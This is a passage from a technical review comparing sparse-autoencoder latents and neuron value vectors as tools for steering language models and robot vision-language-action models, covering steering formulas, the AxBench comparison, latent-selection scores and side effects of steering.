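| 63 image tokens, layer 7 | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| The token the action is read from, layer 23 | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The researchers present the smaller number of blocks as an advantage. But each block has three latents, so the 20.40 blocks contain about 61 latents, more than the 36.25 that the ordinary SAE needed for a better result. Both methods worked notably well. An ordinary SAE trained on 52 million varied activations could redirect the planned movement to another object in new scenes by changing only a few latents at the instruction's noun. Jin and colleagues had much less success at steering towards a chosen target. The models and tests differ too much to attribute this difference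 to the data alone, and these results measure only the first planned movement, so they don't show that the robot would complete the task.

### How far recorded runs answer the objection

Recording a robot model's own attempts is usually easier than collecting new demonstrations. In simulation, 500 rollouts take only computing time, and Jin and colleagues needed a few GPU-hours to train each SAE. On a physical robot, someone still has to supervise the runs and reset the scene, but this takes less skill than controlling the arm. People who have fine-tuned a model on demonstrations can also run those demonstrations through it without moving the robot.

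Recorded runs cover only the situations the robot encountered. If all the cups were upright, the data can't show how the model represents one lying on its side. Demonstrations also leave out many of the situations a struggling robot gets into, because an expert rarely gets into them. Selecting recordings by outcome can remove more of these situations. Grant and colleagues used only successful rollouts to compare averaged and separate tokens, which makes sense for testing whether an SAE preserves good behaviour. The training data for an SAE meant to detect or correct failures should also include failed attempts.

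Important behaviour can depend on a very small part of the data. The study of MolmoAct2 traced the model's ability to recover from failures to less than 1.4% of the fine-tuning tokens, and excluding those tokens from training removed that ability. If someone records activations from only a few smooth runs, the SAE's training data may contain no examples of recovery.

Robot recordings are a poor source of data for finding concepts left over from pre-training. The vision-language backbone of a VLA still accepts ordinary photographs and text, so someone could run captioned images through it, as Rajaram and colleagues did with LLaVA-NeXT, and train the sparse autoencoder on those activations mixed with activations from robot recordings. This would cover many more concepts without any extra robot data. It wouldn't work for a separate action expert, which was never part of the vision-language model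 and only processes planned movements.

None of the three studies of robot recordings tested such a mixture, so it isn't clear how well it would work. A latent learned from photographs might never activate while the robot is working, or might activate without affecting its movements. The mixture also has to include enough robot data for the SAE to reconstruct the activations that occur during a task. A reasonable test would be to train one SAE on robot recordings and another of the same size on the mixture. The test would then compare how often the robot succeeds when each SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations, and how well each SAE can steer the robot using a concept that appears only in the photographs.

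## Steering with SAE features

A latent in a residual-stream SAE writes a fixed vector, just as a neuron does, so people can steer with either in much the same way. The robot experiments with latents covered few concepts and had mixed results. Tests on language models are larger, covering hundreds of concepts, but researchers disagree about what they show.

### Adding and clamping

Steering with a latent takes three steps:

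1. Choose a latent j that represents the concept, usually by its description.
2. Choose a strength.
3. Whenever the model runs, change the residual stream along the latent's decoder direction d_j at the SAE's layer, and let the later layers run as usual.

One way to make the change is addition, which replaces the residual-stream vector x with

x + α d_j

The other is clamping, which sets the latent's activation z_j to a chosen value c. This gives

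x + (c − z_j) d_j

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) keeps the SAE's reconstruction error when clamping a latent, as in the robot studies, so the clamp changes the activation only by adding (c − z_j) d_j. The formula in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) omits this error, so the model also loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

If the latent's activation is 3, adding α d_j with α = 10 effectively raises it to 13, while clamping it to 10 adds only 7 d_j.

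The neuron override adds (α − f_i) w_i, the same form as clamping, so clamping can also weaken a concept that is already strongly active. The main difference is that w_i comes from the model's own weights, while d_j comes from a trained SAE.

The methods also differ in how much computation they add at run time. The model computes f_i anyway, but clamping a latent requires the SAE's encoder to compute z_j. In a JumpReLU SAE, this takes one row of the encoder, or 4,096 multiplications per token if the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. In a TopK SAE, the whole encoder has to run, because a latent's activation depends on whether it is among the k largest. With 32,768 latents, that is about 134 million multiplications per token, still less than 2% of the computation of a model with 8 billion parameters. Addition needs only the stored vector d_j, so the rest of the SAE can be deleted.

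Decoder directions usually have length 1, so α is the length of the shift. Whether a shift is large depends on the model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that the residual-stream vector at the steered layers had an average length of 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. An α of 10 is therefore 29% of the average length in the Llama model but only 0.6% in the Qwen model.

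A constant strength can also make a model repeat a single word. To prevent this, Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, reduces the strength as the model writes:

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

Here t counts the tokens generated so far, and ω and k set how fast the steering strength falls. With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the strength is 600 for the first token, 75 for the second and below 1 by the ninth. This schedule starts the model on a behaviour, such as reasoning step by step, and then lets it continue unaided. It suits behaviours that continue on their own once started better than those that need constant steering.

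### The AxBench comparison

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE steering with other ways of controlling a language model. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the automatically generated descriptions of latents in the public Gemma Scope SAEs, so every concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it.

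Most of the other methods learned each concept from 144 labelled examples, half of which expressed it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the model to be steered wrote the negative ones. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the labelled data for a concept cost less than one cent.

Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on the negative examples from the average on the positive ones, and adds a multiple of the result to the residual stream. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, also steers with one direction but learns it by training on the examples. The fine-tuning methods included updating all the weights, LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, and LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put that instruction before the user's request.

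A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read as fluent text (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is zero if the score for concept, instruction or fluency is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same scoring, give examples. With a latent for alcohol amplified, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave this response 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which makes 1.5 overall. With a latent for China amplified, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This response scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so 0 overall.

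Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept and steering method. They chose the strength that scored best on five instructions and tested it on five others. The table gives the average scores out of 2.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
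| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

SAE latents steered poorly, as did most other methods that add a single vector. Difference-in-means scored higher on average than SAE latents, but it won only 58.7% of comparisons against them, counting each tie as half a win. Prompting did far better than both.

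Bad descriptions account for some of the SAEs' low score. If a latent's description is wrong, the judge looks for a concept that the latent doesn't represent, whereas the other methods have learned from examples of that concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that the automatic descriptions tend to focus on particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Still, anyone who picks latents from a public list has to rely on the same descriptions.

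They also tried using the labelled examples to choose latents, picking whichever latent best separated positive from negative examples. This raised the SAE's concept detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, so the latent that best detects a concept may be a poor choice for producing it.

How far SAEs fall behind also depends on the behaviour. Xie steered Gemma-2-9B to follow formatting rules without including them in the prompt. Difference-in-means produced valid JSON, a structured data format, in 97.6% of cases. The best of three JSON-related latents reached 43.9% and the worst 0%. Ending the prompt with "JSON" instead produced it 67.1% of the time. For writing in lowercase, two latents reached 91.1% and 92.2%, close to the 95.6% for difference-in-means. These percentages are consistent with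 a test of 90 prompts, in which case the gap would be three or four prompts. Neither latent's description mentioned lowercase, so a keyword search would have missed both. Xie also reports that latents beat difference-in-means at eliciting mathematical reasoning.

### Latents that detect and latents that act

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench used many of the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to patterns in the input, while others mainly affect what the model writes next. The researchers score each latent for both roles.

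Both scores start from a list of 20 tokens, L, which comes from the vocabulary projection of the latent's decoder direction. For the input score, they collect the token that activates the latent most strongly in each of 20 to 100 sentences. If T is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that is also on the list:

S_in = |T ∩ L| / |T|

For the output score, they run the model on "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified. They find the token from L that now ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

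P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without it:

S_out = P(steered) − P(original)

The rank has little influence on the score. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token ranked 1,000th has a rank factor of 0.99, so its score nearly equals the increase in probability.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, whose top tokens are "primary" and its variants, has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate amplification did nothing useful, and stronger amplification made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22, whose top tokens include "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it made the model complete "She saw" as a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

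This pattern also held among 100 latents from each layer. Those in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Few latents scored highly on both.

About 60% of latents had output scores below 0.01, and removing them improved steering. But this test measured success by counting how many words from L appeared in the generated text, and the output score already rewards latents that promote those words. AxBench is a more independent test because its judge checks for the described concept.

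On AxBench, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores that Wu and colleagues published for SAEs. Much of the improvement was present before they filtered any latents. In Gemma-2-9B, their unfiltered latents scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, compared with the published 0.191 and 0.140. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge caused this gap. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the scores to 0.546 and 0.470, so filtering improved them by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2.

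The filtered scores are close to LoRA's 0.602 and 0.580, but the comparison is biased towards SAEs because their average covers only concepts whose latents passed the filter, while LoRA's covers all concepts. If the latent for a needed concept fails the filter, the user still has to find another one.

SAE training doesn't depend on a vocabulary, but the output score does, as does naming latents from their tokens. A latent for approaching a cup from its handle side could have a large effect on a robot and still score near zero. An action expert that generates continuous movements has no vocabulary, so the score can't be applied to it without changes.

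The output score could also help people who steer with neurons. Replacing d_j with a value vector w_i would test whether a neuron promotes the tokens on its list after later layers have processed its output. The test would need no examples of the concept and only one short model run per neuron, or six runs for each group of six neurons on the UR5 arm.

### Choosing latents with labelled text

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with human-written labels. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, through Gemma-2-9B and used the tags users had given each post, such as "baseball", as the labels. They did this separately for 11 forums and for SAEs at layers 17 and 32.

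For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active. The latent "predicted" a tag for the post if this share was above a threshold, and they tried thresholds from 5% to 95%. They scored each latent-tag pair by how many tagged posts were above the threshold and how few untagged posts were, correcting for how common the tag was. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs.

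So the method needs at least 50 labelled posts per concept, plus posts without the tag for comparison. That is similar to the 72 positive examples per concept that the supervised methods had in AxBench, so the method doesn't clearly need fewer labels than LoRA or difference-in-means, neither of which requires an SAE. Using the posts took little work because people had already tagged them, but robot recordings rarely have tags for anything beyond the task.

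Choosing the strengths took more work. For each pair, Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 clamping values on 20 instructions, or 400 responses. For most forums, the whole process still took less than 24 hours on one machine with H100 processors.

On several forums, the selected latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. However, the LoRA results came from different layers and concepts. Tags such as "baseball" may be easier to work into a response than automatic descriptions of latents, and the selection kept only the tags with the best-matching latents. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on those descriptions, so LoRA might have too.

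Easier concepts probably don't explain all of the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at how well the responses included the concept, the selected latents came close to prompting on the same tags. The gap was much larger with the automatic descriptions. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their automatic descriptions, and removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. Good labelled text therefore seems to identify latents that can steer, although AxBench's selection using synthetic examples did not.

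The result may not extend to other models. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with the public Llama Scope SAEs. They also found that the judge made some errors. For example, when they amplified a "cavalry" latent, Gemma rewrote a sentence about a chicken to include a horse, and the judge scored the rewrite 0 for the concept. They describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and expect it to be more useful for research than for products.

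### Interpretability and steering

If latents that are easy to describe also steered well, people could choose an SAE for steering by how easy its latents are to describe. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 90 SAEs of about 16,000 latents each. They trained the SAEs on three language models, using five SAE types and six sparsity levels.

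They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each latent from text that activates it, then predict which other texts would activate it. They measured steering on 100 concepts per SAE, using AxBench scoring. For every pair of SAEs, they checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. They summarized the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the more interpretable SAE always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if there is no relation.

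The result was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. It was higher, at 0.54, for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents. For SAEs with about 520 active latents it was −0.22, though a value that far below zero could easily occur by chance. Jørgensen and Hansen found that both sparse and less sparse SAEs could steer well, so low L0 doesn't seem essential for steering.

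Wang and colleagues also proposed a new way to select latents. They amplify a latent and measure the change in

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

where the sum covers the k most likely next tokens. They then favour latents that change C_k the most in either direction. Suppose k = 2 and the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 50% and 30%. C_k is then 0.95. If amplifying a latent changes the probabilities to 90% and 5%, it becomes 1.55. Wang and colleagues interpret a lower C_k as greater confidence, but this example shows that it can rise when the model becomes more certain. Their selection isn't affected, because it ignores the sign.

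This measure doesn't use vocabulary projection, so it can identify a latent whose effects on the output can't be predicted from its token list. But it doesn't show which concept the latent represents, and it still requires a model that outputs token probabilities.

Steering scores averaged over the three models were 0.149 with no selection, 0.260 with the output score and 0.339 with the new measure, which is about 30% better than the output score. Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement, perhaps because they averaged the percentage gains of individual SAEs. They also tested several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the best, which may have inflated the result.

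Their most surprising claim is that interpretability and steering are no longer related after this selection, with a Kendall's tau of −0.069. But this tau was computed between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, not the final steering score. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain. More interpretable SAEs could therefore still steer better after selection, even if they gain no more from it.

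### When the label and the effect differ

A description based on the text that activates a latent covers only when the latent normally fires. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen point out that people usually check such a description by steering with one latent at one strength. They varied the strength, steered with several latents together and compared the effects with those of steering along random directions.

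One latent in Gemma-2-2B activates on statements that identify the model as an AI and compare it with humans. Without steering, 97.2% of the model's answers to three questions about its interests contained such a disclaimer. Subtracting 200 times the latent's direction reduced this to 61.1%, as the latent's label would suggest. It also raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, which the label gave no reason to expect. The text remained as varied as before, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the shift to "we".

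There is little evidence that this is common, since the only clean example is a single latent on three prompts. Steering with a similar latent in Qwen3-1.7B replaced disclaimers with a contemplative voice, but only 12 of 96 responses at that strength were free of heavy repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 latents in the Qwen model and found no further case in which the new behaviour was coherent.

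The tests also show that ordinary checks for broken text can miss a lot of damage. The usual detector flags very short outputs and words or characters repeated many times in a row. It flagged none of the 96 Qwen responses, even though their vocabulary was less than half as varied as normal. A steering test should also measure variety, or it may count repetitive text as a success.

Steering with several latents at once can cause problems that none of them causes alone. In the Qwen model, suppressing any one of three latents related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder left a recipe for tomato soup intact. Suppressing all three at the same coefficient sometimes produced a recipe with meaningless codes in place of ingredients and quantities. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 responses, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers added random directions that disturbed the residual stream by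 a similar amount. Five other groups of three latents produced no codes in 360 responses, though some damaged the text in other ways.

Steering with groups of neurons carries the same risk, since testing each neuron separately may not reveal what the group does. A random group is a useful control only if it changes the residual stream by a similar amount.

At a fixed strength, a latent's effect can also depend on the context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed active latents in Gemma-2-2B and recorded how the scores of all tokens changed in different contexts. They found few latents whose removal changed the scores in the same way across contexts. Removing a latent always changes the residual stream along the same direction, but later layers process that change differently depending on the rest of the text.

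An SAE latent may represent information or support an operation. A latent for Paris might have similar effects in many sentences. A latent that helps the model copy an earlier word should raise the score of a different word each time, so amplifying it doesn't promote any fixed concept. Such latents can still be important. In one task, the model had to find the label that the prompt assigned to certain words. Removing nine latents from a TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active ones left it at 93.6% on average.

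Hoang and colleagues studied removal, so amplification might behave differently. But their explanation applies equally to value vectors, because they are also fixed directions that later layers process.

### Value vectors and latents compared

AxBench doesn't test steering with neurons' value vectors, so its scores can't show whether SAE latents steer better than neurons. Arad and colleagues call neurons poor candidates for steering because they are polysemantic, but don't test steering with them.

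Jin and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, testing both value vectors and SAE latents on the same chip-approaching robot. Neither reliably controlled which colour of chip it approached. However, they amplified value vectors in the vision-language backbone and suppressed latents in the action expert, so the tests differed in the component and type of intervention as well as the source of the directions.

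AxBench would suit a fairer comparison of neurons and latents. Researchers could search for neurons by keyword for each concept, choose their strengths the same way as for latents, and score the results with the same judge. The concepts would also need a source other than SAE descriptions, such as Stack Exchange tags, because SAE descriptions guarantee that each concept has a candidate latent but not a candidate neuron.

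The table compares the two methods on the available evidence. The SAE data requirements come from language models.

| | Value vectors | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data | None to find candidate neurons | None with a suitable existing SAE; otherwise about 5 to 20 million activations to start with for a common concept and 16k latents, and more for rare concepts or larger dictionaries |
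| Labelled data | None for a keyword search; examples can improve the choice of neurons and strengths | None when using automatic descriptions; at least 50 tagged posts per concept in the method of Jørgensen and Hansen |
| Compute before steering | Very little to project the vectors; trial runs to choose a strength | From a few to several hundred GPU-hours to train an SAE; trial runs to choose a strength |
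| Run-time cost | Negligible | Negligible for addition; clamping also requires one encoder row or the whole encoder |
| Concepts reachable | Those that have a recognizable token and neurons that promote it | Also concepts spread over many neurons or without a token, if the training data contains them and the SAE learns them |
| Side effects | Unrelated meanings of the same neuron; conflicting neurons in a group; task failure at high strengths | Merged or absorbed concepts; unexpected behaviour at other strengths; repetitive text or task failure |
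| Strength of evidence | A few small robot studies with mixed results, and some successes in language models | Tests on hundreds of concepts in language models, with results that depend heavily on how people choose latents; mixed results in robots |
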